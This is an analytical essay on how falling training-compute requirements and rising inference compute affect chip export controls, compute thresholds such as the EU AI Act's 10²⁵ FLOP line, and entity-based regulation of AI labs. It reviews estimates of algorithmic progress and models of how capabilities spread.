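# How algorithmic efficiency and inference compute affect compute thresholds, chip controls and the regulation of AI labs

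## Where governments can act on AI development, and what each point depends on

AI governance is the set of laws, policies and institutions through which governments and companies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Compute governance is the part that works through computing power, or "compute", which covers both the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models and the number of calculations those chips carry out. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted which AI chips companies may sell to China. The European Union and California have passed laws that place extra duties on developers whose models took more than a stated amount of computation to train.

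These policies took shape when the most capable models were usually the ones trained with the most computation. That relationship has become less reliable because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, and developers increasingly improve a model's abilities by letting it compute for longer while it works on a task. Whether these changes weaken controls on chips and training runs faster than rules on AI companies depends on what each policy controls and what conditions it needs to work.

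### The supply chain

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the industrial chain that brings an AI model to its users. The chain begins with the machines that print circuits. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses light of a very short wavelength to draw the circuit pattern on silicon, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that do it. Chip manufacturers buy these machines, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, mostly to the designs of other firms, above all Nvidia. The chips go into data centres. Many of these belong to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power as a cloud service. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models in such data centres. Users reach a model through an app or a programming interface,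 or download it if the developer has published its trained parameters (an "open-weight" model).

A few firms dominate the early links in the supply chain. In 2020 TSMC held about 90% of the contract market for chips at the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Samsung held the rest. Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processors was above 90% a little later. These figures are old, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) still describes the chip supply chain as extremely concentrated, and adds high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, to the inputs that only a handful of firms supply.

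*Computing Power* lists concentration as one of four properties that make compute attractive to regulators. Compute is also detectable (a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts), excludable (whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it) and quantifiable (an inspector can count chips and look up their speed). Data, algorithms and trained models have these properties to a much smaller degree. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and a stolen model runs as well as the original. But an inspector who has found a data centre does not yet know which model is running inside it.

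Governments could regulate how AI is used, as they do with products in most industries. They could also act earlier, through "upstream" controls on the inputs to development, before a model exists. There are three arguments for acting earlier. A single copy of a model needs few chips, so nobody can reliably find every copy once the model has spread. Thieves and hostile states will not obey rules on use. And some harms, such as the design of a new pathogen, need only one successful use.

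### Training, inference and what a FLOP count measures

A model is a network with a very large set of numbers, called parameters, whose values are set by training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides training into two stages. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text, images or other data through the network and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by training it further on examples from one field or by using reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones.

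Inference means running a trained model, for instance to answer a question. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while running that same model takes a few. But summed over all users, inference uses more computing power than training. Google reported that inference accounted for 60% of the energy it used for machine learning in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and Amazon's cloud division put inference at 90% of its workload.

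Reasoning models use extra computation during inference to write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and on many problems they do better the longer they work. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) distinguishes two ways a developer can use this computation. Inference at deployment answers users' requests. Inference during training happens inside the company, where a model produces data or feedback that the developer uses to train a model. The distinction matters for regulation because only inference during training is part of making a model, and so can count towards training compute.

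That count is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is the total number of these operations over the whole training process. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format, so one chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰. At that rate, a thousand chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. It would take longer in practice because chips in a large cluster do not run at full speed.

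It is easy, even for specialists, to confuse a total number of operations with a speed in operations per second. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), for example, uses "per second" for a threshold that is a total. Executive Order 14110, a US order of October 2023 that has since been rescinded, used both quantities. It required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and on data-centre clusters able to perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would take about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

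Regulators must also choose which training compute to count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total and, apart from one small robotics model, at most about 14% in the cases they knew. More recent figures weaken this argument. A year later Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20% for post-training, and Ord cites a report that xAI spent roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. If that report is right, counting only pre-training would have left out about half of the compute used to train the model.

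### Three instruments and the assumption behind each

Governments can use export controls to deny a rival the chips used to develop AI. The US rule of 7 October 2022 prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI, and restricted the equipment and software China could use to make comparable chips itself. A government can impose such controls without knowing what its rival is building or which company is building it, but it has to assume that dangerous capability needs a great deal of compute and that the rival cannot get that compute elsewhere. If a modest stock of older chips were enough to build dangerous systems, denying the newest ones would achieve little.

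A compute threshold applies a legal duty, presumption or ban to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. It rests on the assumption that training compute predicts capability. The evidence for this comes from "scaling laws", which researchers found by training many models of different sizes: as compute, data and parameters grow together, a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls smoothly along a power law. Lower loss tends to mean greater ability, but the link to risk is less secure, because ability at a particular task can arrive suddenly and ability is not the same as risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, concede that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They defend thresholds on the practical ground that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test.

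According to Caputo (2025), regulators also used scaling laws to anticipate advances. Large pre-training runs consume visible resources, so regulators could track those resources to see which companies were approaching the frontier and roughly how large their next advance would be. Caputo sees increasing evidence that the period when this worked is ending. Bengio and colleagues support the weaker claim that since January 2025 gains have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute, while more pre-training compute also continues to improve models.

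Lab-layer regulation places duties such as testing, reporting, security and audits on the firms that develop AI models, whichever methods they use. It depends on there being few enough frontier companies for a regulator to know them all and supervise them properly. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten such firms in the United States, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. Any such count requires a definition of "frontier". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad suite of capability benchmarks.

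Compute thresholds and lab regulation often come in the same statute. Under the EU's AI Act, training above 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The threshold only triggers these duties, which are themselves a form of lab regulation. California's SB 53 uses both compute and revenue to decide which firms it covers. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* counts three US states with statutes on frontier safety frameworks.

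A trigger can therefore fail even when the duties it activates are sound. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The model would almost certainly have fallen below that line, even though OpenAI was one of the best-known AI companies in the world. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the law cover companies according to a measure such as annual spending on research or compute. This approach, called entity-based regulation, removes the FLOP count from the trigger.

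### Filters and ceilings

The same compute threshold can be used as a filter or as a ceiling. A filter identifies models that deserve more scrutiny. Heim and Koessler favor this use, in which the FLOP count brings a model to the regulator's attention and the safeguards it needs are then determined by evaluating it. A ceiling forbids training above the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds both ideas among proposals for AI treaties, including a draft by Miotti and Wasil in which the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold.

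*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the most concrete ceiling. The draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is a tenth of the EU threshold for presuming systemic risk, so a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal under the agreement but would not trigger the EU presumption. Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capability, and they think setting it too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

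Barnett, whose analysis builds on that draft, says a ceiling works only if advanced models require large clusters that governments can monitor and models trained below the ceiling remain harmless. To meet the first condition, the draft bans concentrations of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside monitored facilities. Governments would have to find the chips that already exist and track every new one, so a ceiling depends on the chip supply chain being narrow. To meet the second condition, the draft restricts research that would make small training runs more powerful.

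A compute threshold can be too inaccurate to work as a ceiling and still be useful as a filter. If a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has some paperwork to do and the regulator has to give the model some attention. If it misses a dangerous one, the regulator may still find it by other means, such as a capability test. With a ceiling, a single dangerous model trained below the threshold may be the event the rule is meant to prevent.

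### How to tell that a control is eroding

"Erosion" here means a measurable loss of effect under rules that have not changed. For chip export controls, the measure is the delay imposed on a rival, which is the date the rival reaches a given capability minus the date it would have done so without the controls. If a Chinese developer reaches some level in January 2028 and would otherwise have reached it in January 2027, the controls have delayed it by twelve months. If they delay it by six months at the next level, their effect has eroded by half. The date without controls can only be estimated. The delay is also different from one country's lead over another, since a country can hold a lead that owes very little to its export controls. Scher and colleagues think a unilateral American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, but that gap also reflects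 talent, money and an earlier start.

The measure of a compute threshold is the share of dangerous models it catches. If developers produce twenty models in a year with a specified dangerous ability, and sixteen of them used more training compute than the threshold, it catches 80%. The number of harmless models caught also matters, because a threshold of zero would catch every model without helping a regulator tell which ones are dangerous.

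The coverage of lab rules is the share of dangerous development done by companies the rules bind. Development includes training a dangerous model and modifying an existing one until it becomes dangerous. The rest may be done by foreign firms, small firms below the rules' threshold, or people who adapt open-weight models. Coverage doesn't measure compliance, since a company bound by the rules may still break them.

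All of these measures need an agreed definition of "dangerous", a term Ball and Ramakrishnan rightly call contested. One can choose a fixed ability, such as giving a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and count how many models have it each year. Or one can define danger relative to the best models at the time, as *Frontier AI Auditing* does for "frontier". The choice affects whether a threshold is judged to work, because the threshold might keep covering the leading models while more and more models with the fixed ability fall below it.

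The effect of export controls is measured in months of delay and that of lab rules in the share of models covered, so the two can only be compared by how fast each erodes. If export controls lose half their delay while lab rules lose a tenth of their coverage, export controls have eroded faster. Upstream controls seem more exposed because they act on quantities of compute, and gains in algorithmic efficiency and greater use of inference compute both change what a given quantity can do. Cheaper training could also weaken lab rules, which rely on there being few companies at the frontier, largely because training there is so expensive. How much it weakens them depends first on how fast the cost of a given capability is falling.

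## How fast the training compute for a fixed capability falls

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small model released in 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did in 2020, but it scores far higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. By 2025, a developer could therefore have matched GPT-3's score with much less training compute. Anson Ho makes this comparison in a 2026 review for Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI. He calculates from OpenAI's models that the training compute needed for a given MMLU score fell by a factor of 2 to 5 each year.

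If a developer trains several models with one recipe (the same algorithms and the same kind of data) and plots each model's ability against its training compute, the curve rises. A better recipe moves the whole curve to the left, because every level of ability now takes less compute. The efficiency gain is the factor by which the required compute falls. With a gain of 4, the developer needs only 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP under the old recipe. The developer can also keep using 10²⁵ FLOP and get a model that would have taken 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP before. That run's effective compute, defined as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date, is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

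*From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that effective compute at the frontier grows 10× a year. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5× as much compute, hardware investment grows about 2.5×, and better algorithms account for the rest. Only the part that comes from better algorithms and data, the efficiency rate, reduces the compute needed for a capability, and so helps somebody whose supply of compute stays the same.

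If the efficiency rate is g, the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every 12 × ln 2 / ln g months. The rates in the literature give the following results for a capability that first took 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Efficiency rate (g) | Halving time | Compute needed after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 7.6 months | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
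| 60× | 2.0 months | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |

If the required compute falls 3× a year, reproducing the capability after two years would take almost 6,000 A100 chips running at full speed for a week. At 60× a year, it would take about 15 chips for the same time. Barnett cites estimates across this range and concludes that a ceiling on training compute would have to fall as training became more efficient.

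### Two ways of measuring the rate

The more direct method is to choose a fixed benchmark score and list the models that reached it. The researcher keeps each model that needed less training compute than every earlier one on the list, then fits a line to the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. The slope of the line is the rate. Researchers usually have only a handful of models to fit, because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the maximum. One odd pair of models can therefore produce an absurd rate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the compute. If compute kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million.

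The estimated fall in compute also depends on which score is held fixed. In image recognition, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* found that this choice changes the estimate by around a factor of ten. Early models could have reached an easy score with somewhat more compute, so better algorithms seem to have contributed little. But they may have been unable to reach a hard score at almost any size, in which case nearly all of the improvement is attributed to algorithms.

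The other method relates compute, release date and performance in an equation and fits it to all the models at once. This averages over many levels of performance, so researchers don't have to pick one. But according to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024), the fit needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to hold exactly.

### The main estimates

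The best-known figure, about 3× a year, comes from fitting an equation. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published it in 2024, in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. As Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, sets it out, the equation is

L = E + A / (N·q_N)^α + B / (D·q_D)^β

Here L is the model's loss, N its number of parameters, D the amount of training data and E the loss that no amount of training removes. A, B, α and β are constants. The two q terms measure how efficiently a model uses its parameters and its data, and the fit assumes that both grow exponentially with calendar time.

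*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the training compute needed for a fixed capability halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is a 2.7× fall per year, with an interval of 1.8× to 6.3×. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives almost the same range, 2× to 6×. Ho's Epoch AI review, using updated data, gives a much wider interval of 1.5× to 64×. The 8.4-month estimate is now mainly of historical interest because its data stop in 2023 and cover only pre-training.

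*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), extended the work to the models of 2025. They combined 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale, C. They assumed that C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much C rises with each unit of ln F, and b is the quality of the training recipe. To find k, they needed models that shared a recipe and differed only in compute. They had enough data for three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The natural logarithm of the compute needed to reach a fixed C therefore falls by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77, each year, which means the compute itself falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6.

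So their central estimate is 6× a year, but it depends heavily on k. The LLaMA 2 family gives 4× and the LLaMA 3.1 family gives 20×. The full range runs from 1×, which would mean no progress, to 50×.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest of the main estimates. Scher also led the draft treaty with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. He measured "catch-up", the fall in the training compute needed for an ability that some model already has. He scored models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks, then fitted a separate trend line at each of a dozen score levels. The median rate of decline was 16× a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels he trusted most was 57×, which he rounds to 60×. His overall judgement, which also draws on earlier work, is about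 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

Estimates range from 3× to 60× a year, and much of the difference comes from what researchers count. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and its data can produce a figure near either end of that range. The paper separated the progress that all developers shared from the advantages of particular companies and models. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5× a year. The paper also tracked the least compute any model had used to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among the major developers, that minimum fell 50-fold over the period, or roughly 6× a year. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold,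 or roughly 60× a year. Including more developers can only lower the minimum, and it also brings in more models whose compute figures are wrong.

In the Epoch AI review, Ho's best guess is that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 10× a year, counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and bases his estimate on different methods all giving rates of several times a year. That seems about right, although the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies use overlapping sets of models and benchmarks.

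### Reasons to doubt the figures

All these estimates use models that companies chose to train, and Whitfill argues that this choice biases the results. The 2024 equation assumes that every developer in a given year has equally good algorithms, represented by the same q. If labs with worse algorithms compensate by using more data, models trained on a lot of data will perform worse than they otherwise would. The fit will then understate how much data contributes, attribute the difference to the passing of time, and overestimate the rate of progress. If the labs with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit will underestimate the rate. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year came out as 93% in the first case and 16.5% in the second.

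Some evidence supports the first case. β, the exponent on data, is about 0.37 in experiments that keep the algorithms fixed, but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit. The formula for the rate of progress divides by β, so the true growth rate could be nine times smaller. The full correction would reduce 2.7× a year to about 1.1×. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument because the two results could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 paper attributes the gap to the scale of the models in its data.

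Mertens and colleagues estimate that, among smaller models, some developers use compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Even within one company, they found a 41-fold gap in efficiency between models near the top and near the bottom of the range. Ho and colleagues partly avoided Whitfill's problem by estimating k within model families that share a recipe, so that differences in algorithms can't be confused with differences in compute. However, their estimate is based on only twelve models.

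Scher's method doesn't require such an equation, but Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of *A Rosetta Stone*, had a different objection. He argued that the result came mainly from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient training with a lot of compute, so any ordinary model that followed them would look like a large gain in efficiency. Scher repeated the analysis without those two models. The median stayed at 16×, the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and Shah withdrew the claim. He still thought the method was unreliable, because different parts of the data gave rates from 1.2× to more than 19,000×, but he agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up.

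Scher's and Shah's forecasts ended up close together. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher expected somebody to match its score within a year using a twentieth of that compute, and Shah expected it to take about a thirteenth.

Some of the apparent progress may come from training aimed at the benchmarks. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold, and that the gap between efficient and inefficient models was 186-fold instead of 41-fold. They suspect that some developers had targeted mathematics. Ho lowers his estimate only slightly to account for this, because models that improve on tests also improve somewhat at other work. Regulators face a further difficulty because none of these studies directly measures a dangerous ability, and the training compute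 needed for a good score in mathematics may not fall at the same rate as that needed for useful advice on making a pathogen.

Missing data on post-training push some estimates down and others up. The 2024 figure leaves out the gains from post-training, so it understates overall progress. Studies of newer models include some of those gains but mostly count only pre-training compute, which understates the compute used, perhaps by half for Grok 4. But Scher thinks post-training took less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for the vast majority of the models he used.

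Few people have estimated a yearly rate for post-training alone. The main figure Ho knows of is 3× a year, an informal estimate from Anthropic, which didn't explain its reasoning. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that early reasoning models were worth roughly a tenfold increase in training compute on some benchmarks. That was a single step, and part of the gain requires extra inference compute each time the model runs.

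### Where the gains come from

A 10× yearly fall in the training compute needed for a fixed capability seems too fast. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later recipe should be about a million times more efficient, and the two designs do not look different enough for that.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025; figures from the November 2025 version), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested for the gains by training a small transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and replacing its modern components with older ones. Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, the step that lets a network learn more than straight-line relationships, gave a gain of 1.17×, and a newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×. Together, all the innovations tested this way gave less than 10×. The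 gains also did not multiply. Four of the separate results predicted a combined gain of 3.43×, but changing all four components at once gave 1.33×.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the transformer with the LSTM, the older type of network it replaced, at several sizes. The transformer needed about 6.3 times less compute to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times less to reach 4.4, which takes a larger run. The transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute increases, so its advantage grows with the size of the run. They call such an improvement scale-dependent.

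A second change, in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data, works in a similar way. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI published advice that gave too little compute to data, and DeepMind's Chinchilla study corrected it in 2022. At the scales developers now use, following the older advice wastes more compute as runs get larger.

These results imply a total gain of 21,400× over the LSTM when extended to the largest runs in Gundlach and colleagues' data, about 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The switch to transformers contributes a factor of 846 and the new division of compute a factor of nearly 10. Together they account for 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The 2024 study implies a gain of 22,000× from 2012 to 2023, of which Gundlach and colleagues could explain 6,930×, or 2.2× a year.

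The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP and a figure for 10²³ assumes the trend holds at about a million times more compute. The researchers also concede that the LSTM might have scaled better with better settings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that algorithmic progress has favoured large runs, but experiments on models of at most 29 million parameters cannot show this conclusively.

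If the finding holds, there is no single rate of efficiency improvement. A series of modern transformers trained with ever more compute gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to the LSTM, but keeps a constant twofold advantage over a plain transformer. At small scales, the gain is far smaller than the headline numbers suggest. The largest gain came from switching to transformers, which developers have already done, so it is little guide to how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability will fall from here.

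Better data are the main rival to better algorithms as an explanation for the fall in training compute. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for improvement that compute does not explain. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, and increasingly to synthetic text that other models write for a particular purpose.

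*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, tests part of this claim by training models on combinations of public training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12 over the period, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Changing both together cut it by a factor of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 a year, well below the factor of about 44 expected if the two gains multiplied.

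A rate of 1.57× a year, which halves the compute needed every 18 months, is probably too low for AI development as a whole. The experimenters note that they left out synthetic data and that many improvements may help only in larger runs. They add that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text. The experiment is therefore good evidence that data matter a great deal in small runs, but weaker evidence about frontier runs.

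Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can reduce the compute needed for a given capability much more abruptly. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability for about 3% of the compute, a gain of more than thirtyfold. The teacher has to be trained first, but studies usually count only the smaller model's compute. Distillation is also more limited than ordinary efficiency gains. As Ho points out in the Epoch AI review, it reduces the compute needed for an existing level of ability but does not let a developer reach a higher one with the same compute.

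*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that the efficiency of running open-weight models has also improved by about 3× a year, and treats this as agreeing with the rate for training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* calls the match a coincidence and attributes most of the inference gain to distillation. Distillation cannot explain all of the gain in training efficiency, because Ho and colleagues excluded the models they knew to be distilled and still estimated 6×.

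The right rate for policy depends on who is catching up. For a developer that can learn from a stronger model's outputs (distillation), Ho's 10× a year is a sensible central figure and 60× is possible. A developer without access to those outputs or the compute for large runs gets neither distillation nor the gains that appear only at scale, so the training compute it needs probably falls by 3× a year or less.

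## Who gains when training becomes cheaper

Cheaper training helps the developer with the largest budget as well as those with smaller budgets. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5. Many more people could then afford to train such a classifier, and anyone with $1,000 could train a much better one. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) bases a model of AI development on these two effects.

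### The access effect and the performance effect

The model plots performance against the money a developer spends on training compute, so the curve shifts when chips become cheaper as well as when algorithms improve. Each shift has an access effect, because more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, because each developer gets better performance for the same money.

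Pilz and colleagues describe how a capability, X, spreads. Large compute investors, who spend heavily to advance the frontier, reach it first, followed by smaller companies and eventually by individuals and academic groups. By the time the smaller companies have X, the large investors may have a more dangerous capability, Y.

The access effect weakens control over capability X because more and more developers can produce it. A government that supervises three companies can make all three test for X and guard any model that has it. If three hundred companies can train such a model, the government has to find them all, and the first three can't keep X from the others by keeping their own models private. Under the performance effect, the leading developers get the same efficiency gains as everyone else, so they stay ahead and will usually reach capability Y first as well. A regulator that watches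 them closely can therefore expect to see most new dangers early.

Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, call the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its spread to many other groups the "critical period". Governments can use this period to prepare, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the leaders can use their better models for defence. How much a better model helps depends on the danger. It may find a software flaw before a weaker model can exploit it, but even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one.

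Pilz and colleagues assume in their model that every developer's spending stays constant, all developers get the same efficiency gains, and each has only the models it trains itself. They acknowledge that this simplifies reality. Large investors have raised their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, which widens their lead, while a developer that publishes a model's parameters makes its abilities available to everybody at once. Some dangerous abilities may also first appear in models trained on smaller budgets. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took in the same year, and similar tools could help somebody develop a biological weapon.

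### How long a compute advantage lasts

Pilz and colleagues draw their curves without claiming to know the slopes, but a short calculation gives a rough length for a lead. Suppose the leader trains a model today with C operations and a rival can afford only C/R. The rival's compute budget grows by a factor of h a year, and it gets the same efficiency gains, g, as everyone else. After t years the rival can use (C/R) × hᵗ operations, and each does the work of gᵗ of today's. It matches the leader's present model when (g × h)ᵗ = R, which gives

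t = ln R / ln(g × h)

| Efficiency rate (g) | Growth of the rival's compute (h) | Wait if R = 10 | Wait if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | none (h = 1) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10× | none (h = 1) | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 3× | 2× a year | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 10× | 2× a year | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |

A hundredfold advantage lasts only twice as long as a tenfold one, because the rival's effective compute grows exponentially.

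With h = 1 the rival's compute doesn't grow, which would be unusual without outside interference. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, as *From AGI to ASI* estimates, a rival that never raises its spending waits 1.5 years at R = 10 and g = 3. Chip controls are meant to raise R and hold h down. They have little direct effect on g, and the higher g is, the less they achieve. At R = 10, holding a rival's compute flat when it would otherwise have doubled every year delays the rival by almost ten months if g = 3, but by less than three months if g = 10.

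R = 10 is a realistic case. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But those totals include more than training, and the formula uses the ratio between individual training runs, which outsiders seldom know.

By the time a rival matches the leader's current model, the leader will have a better one. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* therefore distinguishes a forward-looking gap, the time the follower needs to reach today's best model, from a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Under the formula, the two are equal only if both developers' compute grows at the same rate. If R = 10 and g = 3 again, and the rival's compute is flat while the leader's has been growing fourfold a year,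 the leader was at the rival's level 11 months ago, but the rival needs 25 months to reach the leader's current level. Most published lags are backward-looking, so they are a poor guide to how long a rival would take to reach the leader's current model if its chip supply were cut off.

Keeping methods secret lengthens a rival's wait. If the rival's compute is flat and it learns of each improvement late, the wait grows by the length of the delay, so a six-month delay turns 2.1 years into 2.6. If the methods never leak, the rival has to rely on its own research, and with gains of only 2× a year it would need 3.3 years. Permanent secrecy seems unlikely. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a frontier lab jumps ahead with a new approach, such as reasoning, and other labs identify the main advances, reverse-engineer them and close the gap.

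Efficiency gains that grow with scale have a similar effect to secrecy, because a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute benefits less from them and so has a lower g. Distillation has the opposite effect because it raises the rival's g.

### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that even companies able to scale their compute exponentially faster than everyone else will eventually have little advantage in capability over "meek" models, which are those trained on a limited budget.

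The argument relies on scaling laws in which part of a model's loss shrinks as compute grows, but each further tenfold increase removes less than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenfold increase in effective compute cuts this removable loss by 30%, and that a meek model starts at 1.00. A leader with ten times as much compute is at 0.70, so the gap is 0.30. Later, better algorithms and chips have multiplied the meek developer's effective compute by a thousand, which lowers its removable loss to 0.343. If the leader now has a thousand times as much compute as the meek developer, its removable loss is 0.118. The gap has narrowed to 0.225, even though the leader's compute advantage has grown from tenfold to a thousandfold. The gap can never exceed the meek model's remaining removable loss.

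*AI* (2026), a research brief about the paper published by the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes a simulation in which two developers start with budgets of $1,000 each. One budget stays fixed while the other grows 3.6-fold a year. The gap between the developers' models widens at first and then narrows. The researchers also found that commercial models converged rapidly, but the brief calls the data for this suggestive and still sparse.

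A smaller gap in loss may not mean a smaller gap in ability. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calls a metric meek if even exponential differences in spending cannot produce a permanent gap in it. A pass rate is meek because it can't exceed 100%. Two models may therefore converge on a benchmark only because both are near the maximum score, and one could still be much better at harder work.

Small differences can also matter a great deal when the value lies in beating an opponent, as in Pilz and colleagues' examples of algorithmic trading and lawsuits. The MIT brief makes an exception for such contests, at least until the competitors approach perfect play. It also says it is unclear whether the argument holds for models trained on synthetic or adaptively chosen data, since these may learn skills that no human has. That second exception is large, because frontier developers already rely heavily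 on synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

The delay between leading and meek models can also grow while their losses converge. In the worked example, the leader's advantage grew from a factor of 10 to a factor of 1,000, so a meek developer improving at a steady rate would need three times as long to match the leader's latest model. But a regulator worried about one fixed ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, mainly needs to know when meek models will reach it, which can happen while the leader is still far ahead on everything else.

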